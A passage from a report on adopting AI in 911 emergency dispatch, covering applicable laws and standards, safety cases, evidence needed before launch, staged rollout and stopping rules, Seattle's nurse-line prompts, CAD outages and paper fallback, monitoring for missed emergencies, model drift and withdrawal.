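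General civil rights laws still apply. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires 911 centres to give direct access to people who use text telephones. Centres that receive federal money must not discriminate by national origin, and failing to serve callers who speak little English can count as discrimination. An assistant that handles 99% of calls well could still put a centre in breach of these laws if most of the other 1% come from one of these groups. States add their own rules. Since January 2026, for example, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

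The industry's standards mostly concern people, buildings and response times, and are voluntary unless a state or local government adopts them. NFPA 1225, from the National Fire Protection Association, sets processing times and covers the reliability of communications equipment. NENA's limits on answering times could reveal that an assistant keeps callers waiting. But a centre might meet those limits with software that picks up instantly but does nothing useful, so it should also measure how long callers who need a person wait to reach one.

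Under a joint APCO and NENA standard from 2015, centres should review at least 2% of calls for quality, along with the most serious cases. That works for checking staff, who make similar mistakes repeatedly, but it would find few of the rare errors that matter most in dispatch AI. At Copenhagen's call volume and error rate, the AI program would miss about 130 cardiac arrests a year, and a random 2% of calls would include only two or three of them.

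| Rule or standard | Limit on AI errors | Test method | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None; the provider chooses thresholds | None in detail | Risk management, testing, oversight and records |
| EU medical-device rules | None in general | Clinical evaluation that the manufacturer justifies | Outside review from class IIa upwards |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | None | None | Hazard log and safety case |
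| US medical-device rules | None in general | Depends on the device | FDA review, unless exempt |
| NENA answering standard | None; it limits answering times | Timing of calls | Prompt answers |
| APCO and NENA quality standard | None | Review of sampled calls | Regular checks on operators' work |
| NFPA 1225 | None; it limits processing times | Timing of calls | Reliable equipment and staffing |

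### Failure targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on failure. Engineers use it for equipment such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. They first decide how much a safety function must reduce a danger, then assign it one of four integrity levels. For functions that operate only occasionally, each level limits the chance that the function will fail dangerously when needed. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule.

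| Integrity level | Failures allowed | Trials without failure needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Copenhagen's cardiac arrest program missed 15% of arrests, so it would not meet even the lowest level. But it recognised more arrests than operators did, which suggests that the level is a poor way to judge it.

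The targets fit learned models badly. Engineers calculate these failure rates mainly for hardware, whose parts break at random. The standard handles software faults through strict development methods, because a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. But a learned model can run exactly as built and still misclassify a call, and nobody can write a complete specification of how people describe a cardiac arrest. The model's miss rate also depends on who calls, so a rate measured in one city may not hold in another.

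Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards can also overestimate the protection they provide together. If the program misses 15% of cardiac arrests and operators miss 22.5%, about 3% would be missed by both, provided their errors were independent. But Copenhagen's operators and the program tended to miss the same patients, so this calculation would greatly overestimate callers' protection.

The targets are more useful for the conventional equipment around the model. A key press that takes the caller to a person, or a timer that transfers a call after a minute, either works or fails. A centre could require 300 test transfers without a failure, or 3,000 if no operator would notice a lost call. Passing these tests would not be enough to meet IEC 61508, which also covers design and maintenance and requires assessors to be more independent as the danger grows.

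### A safety case for one alert

No rule sets a pass mark, so the centre needs to explain why its evidence is good enough. A safety case is a written argument that does this for a specific use in a specific place. The outline below is for a cardiac arrest alert and uses the example limits set earlier. Its overall claim is that showing the alert to call-takers on this centre's medical lines helps them recognise more cardiac arrests without putting other patients at greater risk.

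| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert finds at least 80% of arrests | 85% of 544 arrests in the centre's newest recordings, with downtime counted as misses | The registry includes nearly every arrest | Only 12 of the callers spoke little of the local language |
| False alerts stay within the limit | 26 per 1,000 calls over three months in shadow mode | Next winter's calls will resemble last winter's | The three months included no major storm |
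| Operators make better decisions with the alert | Simulations with planted errors, then alternating weeks with and without it | Operators behave similarly once the trial ends | Copenhagen's trial found no significant gain |
| Operators still recognise arrests when there is no alert | Simulated arrests that the program misses | Operators do not come to rely on the alert | Reliance may take months to develop |
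| A breakdown leaves callers no worse off than before | Staff cut the connection during simulated calls | Call-takers keep practising without the alert | Nobody has tested a slow failure that produces late alerts |

The figures are invented, but each doubt is specific enough to act on. The centre can collect more calls from people who speak little of the local language, or switch off the alert for those calls. It can repeat the shadow test during a storm. If it accepts a doubt without resolving it, a named manager should sign the decision and set a date to review it.

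Safety cases can also become paperwork that defends a decision already made. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A dispatch centre could similarly assume that a product is safe because hundreds of other centres use it. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should therefore write the doubts column, or at least try to add to it.

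### Whether to wait for a trial

People disagree about how much of this evidence a centre needs before software affects a live call, and researchers and patient-safety groups tend to want more. Sujan and colleagues planned a hazard analysis and simulations for the Welsh software, and Blomberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial before Copenhagen put its program into regular use. Patient Safety Learning complains that the NHS moved from cautious pilots to large deployments while its safety rules did not change.

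The case for independent evaluation is strong because suppliers often choose measures that suit them. A misleading measure can stay in use until an outsider checks it, as happened with New York's gunshot sensors. None of the model-building studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed included independent external validation. A small centre may not be able to afford an outside evaluator, but centres with the same supplier can share the cost.

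Requiring a trial for every tool is harder to defend. The Copenhagen trial would have needed about seven years to detect the improvement in recognition that its results suggested, and longer to detect a change in survival. By then the supplier would have replaced the model several times. Requiring proof that a tool saves lives would in practice ban most dispatch AI, including tools that help.

Those who run short-staffed centres point out that waiting also harms people. Karl Fasold of the New Orleans 911 district defends its crash filter by citing the many duplicate calls. The professionals in Carey's survey preferred to start with routine work. Raposo (2026) argues more broadly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only gave more time.

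Nobody has counted the deaths caused by unanswered calls, but we can roughly estimate what a filter like the one in New Orleans might achieve. Suppose the filter gets waiting callers to an operator 40 seconds sooner, the largest gain its supplier reports, and that 10% of cardiac arrest patients would otherwise recover well. At the rate found in Japan, the faster answer would raise that to about 10.7%, or one extra recovery for every 139 arrests. If cardiac arrests were as common among waiting calls as among calls in Copenhagen, about 21,000 waiting calls would include 139 arrests. Patients with other emergencies would also benefit.

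If the filter handled one crash report for each caller it helped, one fatal mistake per 21,000 reports would cancel the gain for cardiac arrest patients. A centre would need about 63,000 reports without a fatal mistake to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower. Three months of crash calls in one city would almost certainly provide far fewer. Monitoring could also miss callers who say yes about the wrong crash. Starting small is therefore reasonable only if the centre has removed the worst hazards by design, because it will not collect enough calls to measure them.

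The two camps are closer than they sound, because a randomised trial is itself live use under monitoring. A centre that plans to start small can switch the software on in randomly chosen weeks. If the software helps, some callers benefit immediately, and the centre can compare weeks to find out whether it does. This costs little more than an ordinary launch. Urgency alone is not a good enough reason to refuse, because a shortage of operators also leaves fewer people to notice errors.

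A third approach requires more evidence for software that has more authority. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, took this approach in 2014 when it sorted medical software into four categories. In a critical situation, software that only informs a clinician falls two categories below software that diagnoses or treats. The AI Act is less lenient because it classifies systems by purpose, although it requires human oversight to match the system's autonomy.

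This approach puts the effort where an error is hardest to catch, but a system can have more influence over decisions than its contract states. Dispatchers usually followed the Swedish ranking software, although it only advised them. Even a transcript can affect the response if a call-taker who misheard the street takes the address from it. A system's influence also grows when the centre is busy, because an operator with ten calls waiting has less time to question advice. A centre should therefore grade a system by how operators use its output during the busiest hour, and move it up a level if they rarely overrule it.

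### Minimum evidence for each level of authority

Authority, measured in that way, seems the best basis for deciding how much testing is enough. The minimums below are a proposal based on the evidence on dispatch errors, attacks and trials, not an existing standard. Meeting them does not show that a system complies with the law. Each level also needs the evidence required for the levels above it in the table.

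| Authority | Tests before it affects a call | First live use | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records or transcribes | At least 300 local calls, with errors in addresses, numbers, symptoms and "not" counted separately for each language in use | Ordinary use, if nobody relies on the text during a call | The centre's own quality staff |
| Advises an operator | The centre's own recordings with confirmed outcomes and about 200 emergencies of each main kind; shadow mode through a surge; simulations with planted errors | Randomly chosen weeks with and without the advice | Someone outside both the supplier and the project team |
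| Ranks or routes calls | About 540 emergencies of each main kind; a full red-team test; waiting times measured with a full queue | A randomised comparison with the existing queue, with every low-ranked call checked against later outcomes | An independent evaluator, who publishes the results |
| Handles a whole call | At least 300 emergencies from real calls to that line, re-enacted by actors, with every one transferred; 3,000 test transfers without a lost call | Non-emergency lines only, with a person listening at first and staff checking every closed call for a missed emergency | An independent evaluator, whose objection stops the launch |

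## Going live: fallback, monitoring and withdrawal

Even with this evidence, a centre cannot foresee every storm, breakdown or unusual caller. It can limit the harm by introducing the software on a small scale, deciding in advance what would make it withdraw the software, and keeping enough staff with the skills to work without it.

### Starting with one shift

The first live use should cover one kind of call on one shift. A day shift is convenient because managers and technicians are in the building, but it gives little evidence about how the software performs at night. Operators must be free to ignore the advice in practice as well as on paper. They lose that freedom if a manager ranks them by how often they agree with the software, or blames them for overruling an alert that proved right.

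The stages below are for a cardiac arrest alert at a centre of Copenhagen's size. They use the example limits set earlier.

| Stage | Where operators see the alert | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day shift, in randomly chosen weeks | At most 12 misses in 50 arrests, and no more than 30 false alerts per 1,000 calls |
| 2 | All shifts, still in randomly chosen weeks | The same limits in every further block of 50, a successful drill at peak load, and the planned comparison of weeks completed |
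| 3 | All shifts, apart from planned shifts without the software | A yearly review against the full written limits |
| 4 | A second kind of call | None of the earlier results count, and the new alert starts in shadow mode |

Software that misses 15% of arrests, as Copenhagen's did, will miss 13 or more out of 50 only about 3% of the time. Software that misses 30% will do so about 78% of the time, so 13 misses is a sensible point to pause. The rule is looser than the yearly requirement of 80% sensitivity because 50 arrests are too few for a precise estimate.

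One day shift would take about six weeks to receive calls for 50 arrests. Arrests count even in weeks when operators cannot see the software's alerts, because it keeps running. Each block adds a 3% chance of a needless pause, or about 14% over five blocks. This risk is acceptable for software that only advises, because during a pause operators go back to working as they did before.

### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

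Seattle's fire department also introduced AI in steps, but could not explain how it was measuring success. The department signed a data-sharing agreement with the Danish company Corti in 2019 and at first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls (Beekman, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, 2026). Since December 2023, the software has listened to all 911 medical calls as they happen. When it classifies a call as suitable for a nurse line, it displays a message on the operator's screen.

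The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the nurse line from Texas. When the line opened in 2022, the Seattle Fire Department expected to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The nurses can give advice, arrange a remote appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026) reports more than 1,000 Uber rides a year. Ambulances that the nurses order are exempt from the city's time standards. Some patients wait hours, and the city does not track how long.

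Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts began. Corti had put the increase at 50% in a 2024 press release, and the department corrected the figure in May 2026. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped the prompts would make operators use the line more consistently, but he later reported that they had not. He still said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

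The 32% rise in transfers shows that operators' behaviour changed, but not whether patients were better or worse off. If demand was otherwise steady, about one transfer in four would not have happened at the old rate. Those callers may or may not have needed an ambulance. The department could check what proportion of transferred patients soon went to hospital as emergencies, before and after December 2023. If that proportion stayed the same while transfers rose, the extra callers were probably suitable for the line. In May 2026 the department had no measures of patient outcomes to share.

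The department says it has been conservative. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that nobody is penalised for ignoring a prompt. Corti said that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's own protocols, that its software supports their judgement, and that the increase in transfers was in line with those protocols. It also said that it is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. These are real safeguards, but a dispatcher can correct a bad prompt only if something in the call shows that it is bad. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the University of Washington is now evaluating the prompts. The evaluation would have been easier if the department had switched the prompts on in randomly chosen weeks.

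In 2022 an operator transferred Pamela Hogan, aged 71, to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, although she called 911 back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care, and AMR settled in summer 2026. The AI prompts began at least 11 months after her transfer, so they cannot have influenced it, but some accounts link the AI to her death. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the results of using the AI. Her case still matters for judging the prompts because they encourage operators to send more people to the nurse line, where waits are still untracked.

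### Telling callers

The department did not tell callers that AI was analysing their words. Its website carried no notice, and the city had not assessed the prompts under its surveillance ordinance. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that anyone wrongly sent outside the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Lombard said the department would be open about its use of AI from now on.

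In August 2026 the same department began a pilot of another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the transcription beforehand and leave it off if a patient refuses, according to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026).

A spoken notice is harder to justify at the start of an emergency call. At the rate found in Japan, five seconds of delay would lower the odds of a good recovery from cardiac arrest by about 1%. If software only listens and advises, a centre can publish what it does and how well it performs, and have operators answer truthfully if a caller asks. The centre should tell callers more when the software's advice changes how a call is usually handled. For example, an operator transferring a caller to a nurse can explain in one sentence that software suggested the transfer and that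 the caller can return to 911 at any time. An assistant that speaks to callers should identify itself as a machine at the start.

### Why a few quiet weeks prove little

Managers may be tempted to expand a system because nobody has died. Suppose a nurse line receives 8,000 transfers a year, and one in 2,000 ends in a death that an ambulance would have prevented. That is four deaths a year. Six weeks would bring about 920 transfers, and the chance that none of them ends in such a death is

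(1 − 1/2,000)^920 ≈ 63%

A line ten times safer would have no deaths in six weeks about 96% of the time. Six weeks without a death is therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the safer line as on the dangerous one. By the 3/n rule, a centre would need 6,000 transfers without such a death, about nine months' worth, to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 2,000. Someone would also have to find out what happened to all 6,000 patients.

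A death can also be misleading, since some patients die whatever the software does. Stopping rules should rely mostly on errors that staff can count sooner. The first rule here applies to any system, and the numbers in the others are examples for a cardiac arrest alert.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The software loses, closes or downgrades one real emergency without an operator's approval | Switch off that function immediately on every shift |
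| It misses 13 or more arrests in a block of 50 | Pause the alert and review every miss |
| It misses three arrests in a row among callers who speak the same language | Hide the alert on calls in that language, and test it on more of them |
| Its output is more than five seconds late on 1% of calls in an hour | Hide the output until a technician finds the cause |
| A patient comes to serious harm after an operator follows wrong advice | Pause that kind of advice until an independent reviewer reports |

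The duty supervisor should be able to apply any of these rules at 3 a.m. without phoning the supplier or a senior manager. The decision to restart can wait for office hours, and someone other than the project's manager should make it and record the reason.

### When the software is slow, wrong or down

Fallback means what operators do when they cannot use the software. It can fail badly when part of the system still seems to work, as an outage in Baltimore shows. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 June 2025, police asked for medics for Dontae Melton, a man in an apparent mental health crisis whom they had handcuffed. They asked five times in 34 minutes, and police dispatchers told them that requests had gone out. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026), CAD had malfunctioned and the fire department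 never received any of the requests. After almost 40 minutes the officers drove Melton to a hospital, where he died. The medical examiner attributed his death to drug intoxication, overheating and restraint, so it is unclear whether a prompt ambulance would have saved him.

Dispatchers, officers and firefighters knew that CAD was failing and discussed the outage over the radio that day, as Belson describes in *CAD outage, confusion highlighted in Baltimore in-custody death*. They needed a rule that, once CAD is in doubt, no request counts as sent until the receiving service confirms it by voice. A supervisor could also have phoned the fire department when the second request brought no ambulance.

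Fallback procedures are often written for complete failures. The Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office's *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (2019) defines a complete failure as one in which dispatchers cannot process and dispatch calls, or vehicle computers appear to be down across all agencies. Dispatchers must then switch to paper immediately. Agencies using decision support also need instructions for partial failures, which are harder to notice.

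| Condition | Warning sign | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | A clock beside the advice shows that it is out of date | Operators ignore it and follow the ordinary script |
| Wrong | Two operators report odd advice within an hour, or the number of alerts jumps | The supervisor switches it off for everyone, and staff recheck every open call it ranked or downgraded |
| Down | An automatic test call gets no response | Calls go straight to people, and dispatchers work from a printed list of open incidents |

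The recheck matters because switching off faulty software does not correct its earlier errors. A caller it wrongly put at the bottom of the queue stays there until somebody checks the call.

South East Coast Ambulance Service's *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) shows how much work a full paper fallback takes. Laptops in each centre keep an up-to-date list of open calls, which staff print when CAD fails. Call-takers write each new call on a card, and a runner carries it to a "gate keeper", who checks that it has an address, a phone number and the other essentials. Another runner then takes it to the right dispatcher. For the most urgent calls, the call-taker holds the card in the air with a purple marker as soon as the essentials are on it, without waiting to finish the questions.

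Working on paper also removes some safeguards. During an outage the service stops its usual checks on overdose and suicide calls and relies on a senior clinician to look for them among the cards. It also stands down its volunteer responders, including any already on their way. AAP's *Outage forces triple zero operators to go pen and paper* reports that an ambulance crew in Victoria, Australia, asked for intensive care support during an outage and was told that the nearest team was too far away, although one was available about 30 km away.

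Returning to the software also carries risks. At South East Coast, technical staff decide when it is safe to switch back. Dispatchers first mark crews still working on paper jobs as unavailable, so that CAD does not offer them for new jobs. Trained staff then enter the calls that have no ambulance yet, starting with the most serious.

### Staff and practice for manual work

The fallback fails if there are too few people to carry it out. If an assistant handled 60% of a centre's calls, roughly the share in Salem's test, and the centre cut its staff to match, the remaining call-takers would face 2.5 times as many calls when the assistant stopped. The centre needs to know how many people it can recall within 15 minutes and which calls can wait, but it does not need to keep enough staff idle to cover the full load. South East Coast pulls trained staff out of classes, audits and office work, and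 considers suspending breaks.

Supplies have to last too. The service keeps at least 20,000 cards, enough for about ten days. Solsaa reported that after Vermont lost its dispatch system in November, the state aimed to have an interim replacement by the end of the year and to train staff in January. Officials were also considering returning to the system that Valcour had replaced. DysruptionHub reported that some dispatchers there were working with paper, radio and phone, which a county sheriff called "just not as efficient".

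Drills should take place at peak load, because a paper system that copes at night may fail during a busy afternoon. When a faulty update disrupted computers worldwide in July 2024, dispatchers in Pima County, Arizona, used paper from about 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. and noticed only a slight delay in passing calls on, according to This Is Tucson. A weekday rush would have been a harder test. CBS News' *A mom says failures in Baltimore's 911 system* reported that heat may have caused the Baltimore failure, and a heatwave can also bring more calls. A centre can run the drill in a spare room, with simulated calls arriving at the rate of its busiest hour and only the staff it could call in at short notice. It should time each call from answer to dispatch and count the lost cards.

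When software rarely fails, staff may forget how to work without it. Baltimore's CAD failed 12 times in 2024 and 2025 and not at all in the first months of 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Baltimore to replace aging emergency dispatch system after in-custody death* (2026), so a dispatcher who joined in 2026 may never have worked through an outage. South East Coast gave its existing staff an eight-hour training day on the paper system and requires a refresher every year.

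Yearly training is probably enough for filling in cards, but not for recognising a cardiac arrest without an alert. To keep operators in practice, a centre can switch the alert off on one shift in 20, or about nine shifts a year for an operator who works 180. If the alert helps, patients on those shifts lose some benefit, so the centre should keep these shifts few and compare results. If operators recognise fewer arrests on them than they did before the launch, they have lost skill, and the centre should add practice on simulated calls.

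### Looking for misses

False alarms are easy to count because each one appears on a screen, but misses stay hidden unless someone looks for them. In Copenhagen, only about one in 1,000 unflagged calls was a missed cardiac arrest. A reviewer who listened to 1,000 of those calls at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. Checking calls against a registry is much more efficient, but many types of emergency have no registry.

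A centre can draw most of its audit sample from unflagged calls that are more likely to be missed emergencies. Out of 50 unflagged calls a week, reviewers might take 20 that scored just below the threshold and 20 after which the caller rang back, the crew asked for urgent help or the patient went to hospital. The second group is meant to catch cases like that of Pamela Hogan, who called 911 repeatedly. The other ten should be chosen at random, because reviewers who look only where they expect misses will not find unexpected ones. If a year's 520 random calls contain no missed emergency, the rate among unflagged calls is probably below 0.6%.

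The system should log its advice, the time, the model version, whether the operator saw the advice and what the operator did. Reviewers can then compare how often the advice is wrong with how often operators override it. If the advice is wrong on 28% of calls and operators override it on only 5%, they must have followed wrong advice on at least 23% of calls. A high override rate may mean that operators are catching errors or that they are ignoring good advice, and reviewers can tell which only from the outcomes of the calls.

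### Drift and updates

A model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model. This is called drift, and it happens when calls, callers or procedures change, for example when a centre rewrites its opening questions or a new community moves into the area.

The quickest check is to count the alerts each week. A centre with 2,500 calls a week and Copenhagen's alert rate would expect about 79. Chance alone would take the count below 52 or above 105 only about once in seven years, so a week outside that range needs an explanation. The count can stay steady while the model misses more cardiac arrests and raises more false alarms, so the centre also has to measure sensitivity against confirmed outcomes every three months. The 215 or so arrests in a quarter would very probably reveal a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, but the 70 in a single month might not.

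An update can suddenly disrupt a dispatch system. In August 2024, a contractor in Washington, DC, meant to send a change to a few test devices but sent it to every device, and the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system went down, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*. A centre can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve any change that goes beyond the test devices, and by keeping the old version ready to restore.

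A new model also needs testing even if it runs without crashing. Staff should run the old and new versions on the same recorded calls and compare the results call by call. Both might recognise 85% of 544 arrests, while the new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. If most of the newly missed callers speak the same language, the update has made the service worse for them even though the overall rate is unchanged. The new version should then run in shadow mode beside the old one before any shift uses it.

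This testing takes weeks, so a supplier that changes its model every month would keep the centre testing continuously. The contract should fix the model version, allow perhaps two planned changes a year, and treat urgent security repairs separately. The same terms should apply to any language model that the supplier rents from another company, because that company may replace it on its own schedule.

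### Sharing incident reports

Serious failures are rare at any one centre, so centres can learn more by pooling their reports. New Zealand's ambulance service St John publishes its serious events every quarter, with causes and remedies. St John's *Emergency Ambulance Service Reportable Events Report* (2026) lists seven events for April to June, four of them in its operations centre. In one, a call-handler did not recognise a high-speed injury and gave the call too low a priority. St John's *Emergency Ambulance Service Reportable Events Report* (2025) describes a seriously ill patient who waited because staff had merged two different incidents. The same kind of error could leave a second crash without help in New Orleans.

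People made those errors, but the same format would work for AI errors. A report on an AI error should add the model version, what the operator saw, whether other centres use the same product, and a dated timeline that a person has checked. The OECD entry on Seattle would have been more accurate with two dates, the year of Hogan's death and the month the prompts began.

Centres should also report near misses, such as when an operator notices that the transcript has the wrong street. Operators will report them only if doing so doesn't count against them.

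### Withdrawing the software

Software often stays in use because nobody has a reason to reopen the decision. A centre can avoid this by giving its approval an expiry date, for example a year after launch, so that someone has to justify renewal with results that address the original aim. In Seattle, one aim of the prompts was consistency between operators, which they did not achieve. They might still be worth keeping for another reason, but the department should support that reason with outcomes before it extends them to sicker patients.

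Lack of benefit is enough to justify withdrawal, even if the software has harmed nobody, because the software costs money (Seattle pays Corti about $260,000 a year) and takes up operators' attention. The contract should let the centre leave without a penalty if the system fails to meet its written limits, and should require the supplier to hand over the logs in a form the centre can read without the product.

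Unless the software is dangerous, the centre should withdraw it in stages, starting with the quietest shift, and monitor waiting times and missed emergencies as it would during a launch. It may first have to hire staff or repeat the training in manual dispatch. If the centre can no longer handle a busy shift without the software, it should restore that ability before renewing the contract, because until then it cannot freely withdraw the software.
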